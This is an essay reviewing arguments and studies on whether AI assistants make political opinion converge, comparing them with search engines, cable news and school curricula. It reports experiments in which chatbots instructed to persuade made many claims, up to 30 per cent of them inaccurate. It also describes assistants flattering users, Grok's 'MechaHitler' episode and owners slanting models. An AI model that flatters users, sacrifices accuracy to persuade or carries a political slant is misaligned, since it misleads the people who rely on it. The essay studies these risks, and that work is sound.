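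The sceptics' hardest argument to answer is that assistants reinforce the views users already hold. If an assistant agrees with whoever is asking, supporters and opponents of a higher minimum wage both become a little surer of their views. The two camps may end up further apart, but average opinion barely moves. An assistant could also flatter each user while tilting every answer slightly to one side, in which case only the tilt would shift the average.

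## The case that assistants bring back a shared, expert-leaning source

In early 2026 a few writers predicted that assistants would narrow political divisions. They expect people on both sides to get much the same account whichever assistant they use, and that account to be close to what experts believe. They think this will mostly do good. The journalist Dylan Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, compared assistants with American network television. The philosopher Dan Williams compared them with a century-old plan for experts to inform the public. Eric Levitz drew on both in *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence* (Vox, 2026).

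### Media that pull people apart or together

Matthews sorts media by how they affect a population's beliefs. A diverging medium gives people more, and more varied, accounts of the world than they had before, and their beliefs drift apart. When a medium is converging, most people get similar accounts and come to share more beliefs.

Matthews's classic example of a diverging medium is the printing press. When books were copied by hand, scribes spent most of their effort preserving what Europe already knew. The press let Lutherans spread their ideas far more widely than earlier heretics could. Following the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein, Matthews puts more weight on how it let readers lay texts side by side, see where they contradicted one another and argue about it. His modern example is social media, where software assembles a feed for each user that may contradict a neighbour's.

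Network television from the 1950s to the 1990s did the reverse. Three companies, ABC, CBS and NBC, dominated national television news in the United States. Matthews, citing a history of the subject by Charles Ponce de Leon, reports that 90 per cent of the televisions in use at the dinner hour showed a network newscast in the mid-1960s, and 75 per cent did by the mid-1970s. These figures leave out homes where the set was off, so the newscasts reached a smaller share of the population.

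Competition between the three networks didn't produce much variety. Each did better by going after the whole public, whereas a channel with dozens of rivals gains by standing out. All three also relied heavily on officials and other established figures. The historian Stephen Mihm (2026), in *AI may reverse political polarization. Don't get excited yet*, connects the end of this period with cable television. The number of national cable networks rose from 82 in 1992 to 174 in 1998, and Americans could pick a channel that suited their politics.

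Matthews concedes that the common ground had a drawback, which was that journalists could lose their jobs for getting ahead of the consensus. In 1961, by his account, the head of CBS, William Paley, fired the correspondent Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, activists who rode buses through the South to challenge segregation. A few years later Smith could say the same things on television without trouble, because the country and the news organisations had changed their mood. Levitz adds that the same system helped the government fight a war "in the name of lies", presumably the one in Vietnam.

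Matthews admits that the two categories are rough. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* describes how printing also drew people together. Printing spread a London standard of English at the expense of other varieties, and it made possible the central record-keeping that modern states depend on. A medium can therefore multiply opinions while concentrating control over how people produce them. The article applies this to assistants, whose users can request an argument for any position, but only from one of a handful of models.

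### Why assistants might agree with one another

In January 2026 an immigration agent in Minneapolis shot and killed Renee Good while she was driving. Elon Musk wrote on X that she had tried to run people over. Someone asked Musk's chatbot, Grok, whether the video supported him, and Grok said it did not. Matthews reports that Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini gave similar answers to the same kind of question, with a few more caveats.

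He attributes the agreement to training data, since the companies train their models on very similar collections of text. The Argument adds that major newspapers and academic publishers make up a much larger share of that text than of the internet. It also points to the few thousand researchers who move between the companies, and to the later stages of training, in which developers steer models toward mainstream expert opinion and away from fringe positions.

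One shooting is weak evidence, but a preprint by the economist Thomas Renault and colleagues, which Hanania (2026) describes in the magazine UnHerd, offers a larger test. They collected about 1.67 million requests in which X users asked Grok or a rival, Perplexity, to check a claim. According to Levitz, the two assistants agreed in most cases and strongly disagreed in only a few. Three professional fact-checkers also rated 188 of the posts. *Fact-check?* (2026) reports that Grok's verdict matched a fact-checker's 57.9 per cent of the time, while the fact-checkers matched one another 59.3 per cent of the time. *Asking Grok* (2026) gives a lower figure from the same research, about 54 per cent. Levitz notes that the version of Grok that nearly matched the fact-checkers' rate of agreement was the one software developers use, so the lower figure probably covers the replies Grok posted on X.

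Grok agreed with the professionals about as closely as they agreed with each other. This is a good result for Grok, but it weakens the idea of an expert consensus. If trained fact-checkers disagree about two posts in five, an assistant often has no single expert view to converge on. The posts people query are probably the doubtful ones, though, and experts may agree more about the rest.

### Patience and profit

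Williams set out his argument in a March 2026 essay, *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*. He argues that social media moved influence away from experts and editors by letting ordinary people publish, find others who agreed with them and organise. Chris Roper's *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* quotes Williams calling assistants "a technocratising force", meaning that they shift influence over public opinion back to experts. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) credits him with the word "technocratising".

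Williams compares AI assistants to an idea from Walter Lippmann, an American journalist who thought the modern world was too large for citizens to understand at first hand. Lippmann wanted "intelligence bureaus" to gather facts scientifically and explain them to the public and to officials. According to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, Williams thinks profit-seeking companies have unintentionally built something similar.

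Unlike Lippmann's bureaus or the network newscasts, an assistant can answer each person's questions for as long as that person wants to continue. Williams also thinks that people resist experts because being corrected threatens their status. Levitz adds that admitting an error in front of others can feel like admitting that one is less intelligent, and that experts on social media are often rude when they correct people. A conversation with an assistant is usually private, and the assistant is not competing with the user for status.

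Levitz supports this with a 2024 study in which people who believed conspiracy theories debated them with a chatbot and changed their beliefs in a lasting way. But researchers arranged those debates, and in ordinary life the believer would have to start one.

Williams and Levitz also argue that developers make money from accuracy. A social media company sells its users' attention, so a video claiming that the earth is flat earns more than a lecture on astrophysics if more people watch it. AI companies mainly want to sell models that do useful work, and a law firm will not pay for one that gets case law wrong. Levitz doubts that a company could easily build a model that reasons carefully for lawyers and tells everyone else what they want to hear. Williams adds that spreading falsehoods carries legal and reputational risk. Hanania argues that few customers choose products for their politics.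 In 2021 conservative influencers promoted a $500 "Freedom Phone", which turned out to be a rebranded Chinese handset that normally cost $119. He expects people to choose the most useful assistant, whatever its maker's views.

Grok is the main test of this argument. In 2025 xAI instructed it not to avoid politically incorrect claims and to assume that the media were biased. Within days Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI reversed many of the changes. This is good evidence that a crude attempt to give a model a political slant can ruin the product, but weaker evidence about a careful one. Hanania thinks Grok still has a subtle tilt to the right, and The Argument cites a New York Times analysis that found Grok had shifted right on questions about government and the economy.

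Commercial pressure, like competition, mostly corrects faults customers can see, so it leaves developers much freer on contested questions such as the minimum wage. The incentive could also change. Levitz worries that a company losing the business market might copy social media and train its model to keep people engaged.

### Concentration as a benefit

People who welcome a shared source and people who fear concentrated influence agree on many of the facts but differ about what follows from them. The Argument expects a few companies to dominate because only the largest can afford the computing power. Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, reports that OpenAI now counts more than 1.2 billion users a week, far more than any American newscast ever reached. If models converge as Matthews expects, their leans will not cancel out, however many companies there are. Critics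 of concentration see that as the worst case, while Matthews and Williams think it makes a common picture of the world possible, as long as the shared lean is toward the evidence.

That condition depends on the people who run the companies. Roper objects that assistants replace one set of media owners with another, and that the new owners have no interest in "speaking truth to power". Levitz's worst case is an authoritarian government that programs the major assistants to endorse its account of events. Williams's appeal to profit only partly answers Roper, because a government can change what is profitable.

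Williams concedes to sceptics that most people pay little attention to politics and that economic and political forces matter more than new media. He thinks bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want would very likely do more to weaken right-wing populism than any change in the information people receive. He expects assistants to matter "at the margin". He also calls his thesis "highly speculative" and says it is based mainly on his own heavy use of assistants, as Hvylya reports. Williams is a philosopher, so the questions he asks them may differ from most people's.

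Matthews and the sceptics disagree about which way assistants move opinion. Nyhan and colleagues expect assistants to reinforce existing views, and Matthews's greatest doubt about his own theory is that flattery might do that. Mihm cites a study in the Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication in which people who discussed political issues with chatbots tended to moderate their views, and John Burn-Murdoch's analysis of survey questions put to chatbots also suggests a moderating effect. But for Matthews's theory to hold, people must move toward expert opinion, and moving toward the centre does that only when the experts are there.

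These writers all compare assistants with social media, which makes assistants look better than they should if people mostly use them in place of something other than social media. Kotran limits the claim to people who turn to chatbots "instead of scrolling a feed". He cites a 2026 Pew survey in which 42 per cent of American adults used chatbots to search for information, more than for any other purpose, and Matthews describes ChatGPT as a "super-Google". This suggests that an assistant is more likely to replace a search engine than a feed, so someone might ask ChatGPT about wages at lunch and still scroll through X all evening.

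### When the experts are wrong

When many people rely on the same source, its mistakes reach all of them. A survey in the late 1970s found that about nine in ten American economists thought a minimum wage raised unemployment among young and unskilled workers. In the 1990s David Card and Alan Krueger compared fast-food restaurants on either side of a state border after one state raised its minimum wage, and found no loss of jobs. Economists have argued about it ever since. An assistant in 1980 that followed expert opinion would have told everyone the matter was settled. Levitz calls this "the bad kind of consensus", and fears that assistants will make experts' honest mistakes harder to detect.

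Experts also have politics. Williams himself describes the view that social media disrupted as the "technocratic progressivism" of a liberal establishment. The Argument reports that when the journalist Kelsey Piper put the same 15 questions to three chatbots, one of them Chinese, they tended to express liberal, secular values even in languages whose typical speakers do not share them. In the fact-checking study, Grok and Perplexity judged Republicans' posts inaccurate more often than Democrats'. Hanania and Levitz see this as accuracy, because other research finds that Republicans share more false information. A Republican who thinks that fact-checkers and researchers are biased will see it as further evidence of bias, and agreement between assistants and experts cannot settle that dispute.

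Williams accepts much of the objection. He writes that expert opinion is "often biased and wrong" and that assistants might reduce the variety of thought in society. He replies that these are old problems with relying on experts, and that people can deal with them only if they first see assistants as a correction to social media. According to The Argument, ChatGPT's mistakes usually resemble a confused memory of an encyclopedia entry and rarely resemble a conspiracy theory.

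The reply is strongest on questions of fact. A person who wonders whether an election was stolen or a vaccine is dangerous will usually do better with the mainstream answer than with a social media feed. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Chatbots* that the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects "virtually all" simple factual questions to move to chatbots, and thinks journalists will then put more of their effort into contested ones. The reply is much weaker on moral questions. Economists, for example, have no special authority on whether better pay would justify some lost jobs.

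Assistants do have one advantage over the networks. They will usually give the case against the consensus to anyone who asks, though the user has to suspect that there is one. Viewers in 1961 could not ask CBS for the argument Smith lost his job over.

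## How strongly search engines, editors and teachers move opinion

Studies have found that search engines, editors and teachers can each change what people think. Estimates of the effect range from a fraction of a percentage point to nearly twenty points, and much of that spread comes from differences in study design.

### Search engines

Most claims about the power of search rankings go back to five experiments with 4,556 people, which Epstein and Robertson (2015) described in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact*. Epstein (2023) reprinted the paper in *America's Digital Shield* as part of his testimony to a US Senate committee.

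Participants read short biographies of the candidates and said whom they would vote for. They then researched the candidates for up to 15 minutes on a mock search engine and chose again. Everyone could open the same 30 real web pages, and only the order differed. In the experiments with two candidates, one group saw the pages favouring the first candidate at the top, another saw the reverse, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither.

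Four of the experiments asked Americans, who were unlikely to have views on the 2010 Australian election, to choose between its candidates, Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott. In the largest, with 2,100 people online, the number choosing the candidate their search rankings favoured rose by 37.1 per cent after the search. The fifth experiment took place in India during the 2014 general election, with 2,150 undecided voters who knew the three main candidates well, and the rise was 10.6 per cent.

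This percentage, which Epstein and Robertson call "vote manipulation power", is easy to misread. In the large American experiment, 701 of the 1,400 people in the two slanted groups preferred the favoured candidate before searching, and 961 did afterwards. The increase of 260 is 37 per cent of 701 but only 19 per cent of 1,400. Compared with the control group, which drifted toward Gillard without any slant, each slanted order shifted the vote by 18 to 19 percentage points. That is still a very large effect for a session that averaged about five minutes.

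In *Watching the watchers*, the computer scientist Katharina Zweig, who thinks the figures give an exaggerated impression, recalculated the Indian result and found that the slanted rankings had added between 2 and 4 per cent of each group to the favoured candidate's vote. She also traced two much-quoted numbers. The claim that rankings can shift preferences by "20% or more" matches the Indian result only after Epstein and Robertson left out 56 participants who had turned away from the candidate their rankings favoured. They argue that a search engine could learn which users react that way and not show them the slanted list, but they identified these people only afterwards. The 80 per cent figure comes from moderate Republicans, one of many subgroups they examined, and anyone who examines enough small groups will find an extreme result by chance.

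Epstein and Robertson estimate the largest winning margin that rankings could overturn by multiplying the share of voters who are online, the share of those who are undecided, and the vote manipulation power. The formula works in an evenly split two-person race, because each voter who switches takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. Zweig therefore goes too far in objecting that the vote manipulation power adds together slants toward opposing candidates, when a real manipulator would favour only one. The assumption that a laboratory effect would hold in a real campaign is weaker. In Epstein and Robertson's example, 80 per cent of voters are online, 10 per cent of those are undecided and the power is 25 per cent, which gives a margin of 2 points. With the Indian figure of 10.6 per cent for the power, the margin is below 1 point.

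Epstein and Robertson accept that the shift may be temporary, since they asked people for their votes minutes after the search. They expect it to grow if people see slanted rankings repeatedly. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, a later paper, reports that repeated exposure to similarly biased content can cause larger shifts. But the shifts cannot simply add up. If one slanted search a week won over 3 per cent of the remaining opponents and nothing wore off, half of them would have changed sides within six months. Nobody has seen opinion move like that, though there is also no known case of rankings slanted so heavily for so long.

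Warnings reduce the effect of slanted search rankings but do not remove it. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, repeated the experiment with 3,600 people and the 2015 British election. Without a warning, the number choosing the favoured candidate rose by 39.0 per cent. A banner stating which candidate the rankings favoured cut this to 22.1 per cent, and adding a label to every result cut it to 13.8 per cent. Only alternating the two sides' pages removed the effect. Without a warning, about one participant in twelve showed any sign of noticing the slant, and those who did moved further toward the favoured candidate than those who did not. Epstein and Robertson had suggested that people trust the order of results so much that they take a visible lean as confirmation. Another possible explanation is that some participants noticed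 the slant because they had read more of the top pages.

Newer work supports the basic finding and narrows where it applies. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) used the same mock search engine to test views on artificial intelligence, fracking and whether people are born gay. The number choosing the favoured view rose by 25.0, 30.9 and 17.8 per cent respectively. This is a weaker replication than its date suggests, because Epstein led it too, at least two of its three experiments date from March 2016, and it excluded people who already had strong views on the topic. A separate team, Wang, He and colleagues (2026), gave 483 people slanted result pages and AI-generated podcasts in *From SERPs to Sound*. Attitudes changed more on moderately controversial questions, such as whether mobile phone radiation is safe, than on abortion,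 gun control or refugees. Slanted rankings seem to have the most effect on people who don't yet know or care much about a question.

None of these experiments tested whether Google's real results are slanted. For *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022), later published in Nature, Ronald Robertson, Epstein's co-author in 2015, worked with Green and colleagues to recruit a few hundred Americans around the 2018 and 2020 elections. The participants installed a browser extension that saved their Google results. The researchers scored news sites from −1, for sites that only Democrats shared on Twitter, to 1, for sites that only Republicans shared.

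Robertson and colleagues found that in 2018 the gap in partisan lean between strong Republicans and strong Democrats was 0.062 in the news Google showed them, 0.106 in the results they clicked and 0.206 in all the news they visited online. In 2020 the gaps were 0.037, 0.096 and 0.134. So Google showed the two groups fairly similar news, and their own choices widened the gap. This is good evidence against the idea that search engines confine each party to its own version of events. It is weak evidence about whether one company could slant everyone's results, because a slant shown equally to all users would not appear as a gap between them. The researchers also scored whole sites rather than articles, and did not measure whether opinions changed.

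### Editors

Fox News, a conservative cable channel, started in October 1996 and was available in a fifth of American towns by November 2000. Which towns got it depended largely on its deals with local cable companies. DellaVigna and Kaplan, in *The Fox News Effect* (2007), used this as a natural experiment, in which something close to chance decides who is exposed. Across 9,256 towns, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more between 1996 and 2000 in towns that had gained Fox than in towns that had not. The towns that gained Fox had not been drifting toward the Republicans before it arrived.

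That is an average over everyone who voted, including people who never watched. To estimate the effect on viewers, DellaVigna and Kaplan calculated a persuasion rate, the share of people not already on a side who move to it because of exposure. Fox persuaded 3 to 8 per cent of its non-Republican viewers if a viewer is anyone who remembered watching it in the past week, and 11 to 28 per cent if a viewer is someone whose diary recorded at least half an hour of it. The effect was smaller in towns with more cable channels, as one would expect if competing sources offset one another. It also extended to Senate races that Fox barely covered, so viewers seem to have absorbed a general outlook as well as opinions about George W. Bush.

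The main weakness of DellaVigna and Kaplan's estimate is the data on which towns had Fox. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, found that nearly 40 per cent of the places counted as lacking the channel actually had it. Such errors normally make an effect look smaller, but with better data the estimate fell to between 0.26 and 0.36 points.

Martin and Yurukoglu used a different source of near-random variation, Fox's channel number. People watch a channel more when it has a low number in the cable listings, and the numbers depended heavily on when each cable system had a free slot. A Fox channel number one standard deviation lower led people to watch about 2.5 more minutes a week, which raised the Republican vote by 0.3 points among those who watched more because of it. Two checks suggest that cable companies were not giving Fox better positions in conservative areas. Fox's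 number did not predict how a county had voted in 1996 or how much local satellite subscribers, who saw a different national listing, watched the channel. The same method found no clear effect for the liberal channel MSNBC.

They then built a model to estimate how the Republican vote would have differed if Fox had not existed. It would have been 0.46 points lower in 2000, 3.59 points lower in 2004 and 6.34 points lower in 2008, with the effect growing as Fox gained viewers and moved further right. The later figures need more caution than the first, because the model extrapolates from the effect of a few extra minutes of viewing to the absence of the whole channel.

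Martin and Yurukoglu's model is also relevant to two of the arguments about assistants. They estimate that Fox would have drawn a larger audience with a more centrist slant, so competition for viewers did not pull it back to the center, although a smaller, more distinctive audience may have been worth more to advertisers and cable companies. They also calculate that in 2008 the owner of Fox alone could have swung the vote by 16 points by changing the channel's slant from the one that most helped one party to the one that most helped the other. A single owner of Fox, CNN and MSNBC could have swung it by 29 points by doing the same with all three. They call this a worst case because the calculation assumes that the owner cares only about votes.

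A newspaper's slant does not always move votes in the expected direction. Martin and Yurukoglu cite an experiment by Alan Gerber, Dean Karlan and Daniel Bergan, who gave households in Virginia free subscriptions to either the Washington Post or the more conservative Washington Times before the 2005 election for governor. Receiving either newspaper raised the Democratic vote. Perhaps the news that autumn was bad for Republicans in any paper, and reading more of it affected votes more than the editors' politics did.

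The Fox studies measure persuasion, but editors also influence which subjects people discuss. King, Schneer and White tested this in *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas* (2017), using 48 mostly small American news outlets. Small groups of outlets agreed to publish articles on a subject the researchers had approved, such as an aspect of immigration, on dates the researchers picked at random. Over the following week, the articles produced 13,166 extra Twitter posts in the broad policy area, equal to 62.7 per cent of a normal day's posts. Spread over the week, that is about 9 per cent more discussion than usual.

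Because the publication dates were randomized, this is unusually strong evidence that journalists set the agenda, and that a handful of small outlets can do it. But people can talk about a subject without changing their minds about it. King and colleagues ran the experiment on Twitter between 2014 and 2016, and Twitter's users were never a cross-section of the public.

Two studies suggest that television's effects last as long as people keep watching. DellaVigna and Kaplan found that the effect of Fox, which stayed on the air, did not shrink between 2000 and 2004. In 2020 David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular Fox viewers to watch CNN instead for a month. The viewers' beliefs and attitudes shifted, but most went back to Fox when the payments stopped, and the shifts largely faded.

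### Teachers

The best evidence about schools comes from changes to the required curriculum. Between 2004 and 2010, China introduced new high school politics textbooks, one group of provinces at a time. In *Curriculum and Ideology*, Davide Cantoni and colleagues (2017) compared the new texts with the government's stated aims for the reform and surveyed nearly 2,000 students at Peking University. Because provinces switched at different times, they could compare students from the same province who entered high school just before and just after the change.

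Students who had used the new books had more positive views of how China is governed, different views of democracy and less faith in free markets, all in the direction the government wanted. The shifts were modest compared with the ordinary differences between students, and evidence that behaviour had changed was mixed. The main weakness is the sample, because Peking University takes some of the most successful pupils in the country, who may have learned the textbooks unusually well. Students in an authoritarian state may also give approved answers they don't believe, but that could explain the whole difference only if the new books had also taught them which answers were approved.

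Benjamin Arold (2024) used a similar design in the United States for *Evolution vs. Creationism in the Classroom*. American states have expanded or reduced the coverage of evolution in their science standards at different times, so Arold could compare neighbouring year groups. Pupils who learned more about evolution at school were more likely to accept it as adults and to work in the life sciences. They were no less religious, and their political attitudes did not change. So a curriculum can have a lasting effect on the belief it teaches without changing people's wider politics, even when the subject divides Americans partly along political lines.

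Individual teachers are harder to study. The usual worry is about university professors, who in the United States are mostly to the left of their students. Mack Mariani and Gordon Hewitt's *Indoctrination U.?* (2008) combined surveys of staff and students at 38 private colleges and found no sign that the politics of a college's professors affected how its students' politics changed. This doesn't rule out influence by individual professors, because students choose their colleges and courses, and an average over a whole staff would miss a lecturer who pulled one class to the left while a colleague pulled another to the right.

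The studies of schools and colleges are consistent with each other if teaching shapes opinion mostly through repetition and agreement among teachers. Chinese pupils met the same account in every politics lesson, from every teacher, and had to reproduce it in examinations, whereas American students hear dozens of professors who disagree with each other, many of whom teach subjects with no politics in them. China's reform therefore shows the effect of a central decision carried out by thousands of teachers, and gives little evidence of how persuasive any one of them was. Of these cases, it is the closest to a developer changing the rules for an assistant that everyone uses, although teachers could skip a page or show their disdain for it.

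### Laboratory effects and field effects

The persuasion rate can be used to compare a search experiment with a television channel. By Zweig's calculation, slanted rankings won over between 3 and 10 per cent of the Indian voters who had first preferred another candidate. One estimate for Fox is similar, at 3 to 8 per cent, while another is 11 to 28 per cent. Similar rates don't mean that a few minutes with a search engine have the same effect as four years of cable news.

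The researchers in India paid people to search, controlled what they could find and asked how they would vote immediately afterwards. Participants had no time to hear the other side from a friend, forget what they had read or lose interest in politics. Fox News had years to influence its viewers, but it had to attract them first, and its effect had to last until polling day despite rival channels and campaign advertising. A shift in the official vote count is therefore evidence of a stronger influence than the same shift on a questionnaire given right after a search.

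Field studies can also understate a source's influence, particularly when they take the source away from people who already use it. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users of X to use either its algorithmic feed or its chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Switching users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved their opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, though it did not change which party they supported. Switching users from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one changed neither their opinions nor which party they supported.

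Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference partly to whom users followed. The selected feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the switch. An earlier study of Facebook and Instagram, which only turned the selected feed off, found no effect on political attitudes. Studies of assistants will face the same problem more often as more people use them. An experiment that asks regular users to give up ChatGPT for a month may find little change, even if ChatGPT had already changed their views.

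Most experiments with chatbots so far resemble the search experiments. A paid participant has one conversation on a topic the researcher picked and reports an opinion soon afterwards. The chatbot that moved Trump voters toward Kamala Harris is therefore best compared with a slanted page of search results or a single article. Its 3.9-point effect can't be compared directly with the half-point that Fox added to the Republican vote, because the first is a movement on a rating scale and the second is a change in how whole towns voted.

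## Whether conversation persuades more than reading

Several teams have tested something close to the claim that a conversation changes minds more than reading the same arguments. They told a chatbot to persuade the participant, so an assistant not told to take a side may have much less effect.

### A chat against a short text

By far the largest test is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Several of the researchers work at the UK government's AI Security Institute. The paper reports three experiments, run between December 2024 and May 2025, with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten messages with a chatbot arguing for a position the researchers had chosen, and then rated the statement again.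 A control group had no persuasive conversation, and the persuasion effect is the difference between the two groups' average opinions afterwards. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

Other participants read a 200-word persuasive message by the same model instead. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the conversation moved opinions 2.94 points further than the message did, an advantage of 41 per cent. With GPT-4.5, the message moved opinions 6.9 points and the conversation moved them 3.6 points further, an advantage of 52 per cent. A month later, most of the conversation's effect on the GPT-4o participants had faded, as sceptics such as Simon and Altay would expect, but between 36 and 42 per cent of it remained.

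The experiment clearly shows that conversation persuaded more than reading, but it doesn't show that the replies were the reason. Someone who chats for nine minutes also reads far more than 200 words. In a similar American experiment, reported in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), the median participant typed 68 words and the median chatbot wrote 757. More words leave room for more facts, and in the British experiments each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion.

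Facts probably explain only part of conversation's advantage. The average British conversation contained 5.6 checkable claims. Even if the 200-word message had contained none, the extra claims would account for less than two of the roughly three extra points. This is a rough estimate because GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 probably made more claims than the average, which includes weaker models. A cleaner test would have one group read transcripts of other people's conversations, which would keep the words the same and remove only the chance to reply.

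Smaller studies have not found a clear advantage. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages on controversial American issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), which pooled comparisons between models and human persuaders, found no significant difference between eight one-shot formats and four interactive ones, although the interactive ones did slightly better. Four interactive formats are too few for a firm conclusion, and a study with a few hundred people in each group can easily miss a difference of three points on a 100-point scale. The British study deserves more weight because it is larger.

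### What a reply adds

A chatbot can answer the objections a person raises, whereas a leaflet's writer has to guess them. If a cleaner who wants a higher minimum wage types that the cleaning company made record profits last year, a chatbot arguing against the increase can accept the point and reply that the same law would apply to the corner shop. It can also drop arguments the cleaner already accepts. It can do this with very little input, since 68 words over seven turns is fewer than ten a turn.

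Chen and colleagues used a language model to rate 4,790 conversations from their study for ten tactics, then compared the ratings with how far each person's opinion had moved. Opinions moved less in conversations where the chatbot rebutted or challenged the participant, and more where it suggested something concrete to do, such as calling a state representative. The researchers caution that these are only associations. A chatbot probably rebuts more often when the person is resisting, and people who are resisting move less whatever it does. Still, the pattern suggests that an assistant can answer an objection without treating the user as an opponent, as good teachers learn to do.

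### Personal data

Many people believe chatbots persuade because they have information about the person they are talking to. Bailey and Torres expect cheap, customizable chatbots to replicate a "personalized, trusted engagement" that used to take large budgets and staff. The belief is older than chatbots. After the Brexit referendum and the American election of 2016, the consultancy Cambridge Analytica became notorious for claiming it could target individual voters.

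Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of giving a model personal information. In the simplest, they put the person's starting opinion and explanation of it in the model's instructions. In the second, they fine-tuned the model on conversations labelled with participants' opinions and nine facts about them, such as age, gender and party. In the third, they trained a separate model to use all this information to pick the most persuasive reply. Across the three methods, personal information added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, an increase of about 5 per cent, and no single method added more than one point in any of the experiments. The sample was large enough to show that this small gain is real.

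Personal data also seems to add little when there is no conversation. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write each participant a single message based on their personal data. These messages were persuasive, but not measurably more so than untailored ones. Using single messages avoids a possible problem with the later experiments, where chatbots without personal data could still read what people typed, which might have hidden the value of the data.

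The best-known result on the other side comes from Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, where people debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had demographic information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent would end up agreeing with it more were 81.2 per cent higher than in debates with a human who lacked that information. An increase of that size turns an even chance into about 64 per cent. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites the figure as evidence of a consensus that personalization is decisive, and describes it as a comparison with a persuader who lacked personal data. But because that persuader was also human, the figure combines the effect of having the data with the effect of being GPT-4.

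Other evidence is mixed. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that messages tailored to personality or values can persuade more than generic ones, but that large studies find little gain over a strong generic prompt. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) compared donation appeals in two studies. Personalized appeals raised more than generic ones in one study but not the other. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both, so an assistant that has misjudged its user could be less persuasive than one that knows nothing about them.

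Tailoring can help much only if people differ in which arguments persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues take their result as a sign that such differences are small. If so, a good argument about the minimum wage would shift a café owner's view about as much as a cleaner's, even though they start with different views. None of these experiments tested an assistant that had stored months of someone's messages, which might reveal more than a questionnaire does. So far, chatbots' persuasive power seems to come mostly from their arguments and the conversation itself, and only slightly from what they know about the user beforehand.

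### Facts, training and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues also randomly assigned the chatbots one of eight sets of instructions. Chatbots given the simplest instruction, to be as persuasive as they could, moved people 8.34 points. Telling them to concentrate on facts and evidence raised this to 10.60 points, 27 per cent more. Some techniques from political psychology did worse than the simple instruction, including moral reframing, which means arguing for a policy in terms of the listener's own values.

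Larger models were generally more persuasive, by 1.59 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. The pattern disappeared among models that companies had finished training in their own ways. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were probably much bigger. The August 2024 version, thought to be the same size as the March one, moved people only 8.6 points. So OpenAI's update, which presumably had nothing to do with politics, made the model more persuasive by about as much as the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. A developer could make its assistant more persuasive without intending to, although the effect would show only when somebody told the assistant to argue.

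The researchers then trained models to persuade. Having a model imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no significant difference. They had more success when they used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how persuasive a reply would be. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest predicted score. This added 2.32 points to the 7.3 that freely available models achieved without it, and it made a small model, of a kind that can run on a laptop, about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Persuasive chatbots are therefore not limited to the big companies, but those companies have most of the users, and a campaign running its own model would still have to find people willing to talk to it.

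The chatbots tended to be less accurate when they were more persuasive. An automated check, which the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81 per cent of the chatbots' claims as accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue from information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and the accurate share fell from 78 to 62 per cent. They estimated that a chatbot using every technique at once would have an average effect of 15.9 points, and 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, more than most people could check while chatting, and 30 per cent of them would be inaccurate.

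The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, not the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior researcher on the project, suspects that a chatbot pushed to supply more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*).

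### Presidential and parliamentary candidates

People tend to hold firmer views about a presidential candidate than about most policies. Rand also helped lead the experiments on candidates in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues (Nature, December 2025). About two months before the 2024 election, more than 2,300 Americans rated Kamala Harris against Donald Trump on a 0 to 100 scale, exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot, and gave a new rating. The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot that supported one of the candidates, so the main evidence is how ratings changed in the two groups. According to Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*, the chatbot had access to each person's initial preference.

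This experiment produced the 3.9-point shift toward Harris among likely Trump voters. Harris voters moved toward Trump, but by less. In Canada, 1,530 people took part in the week before the 2025 federal election, and in Poland, 2,118 took part in the two weeks before the presidential vote. Chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points in both countries. Waldron quotes Rand calling this "shockingly large".

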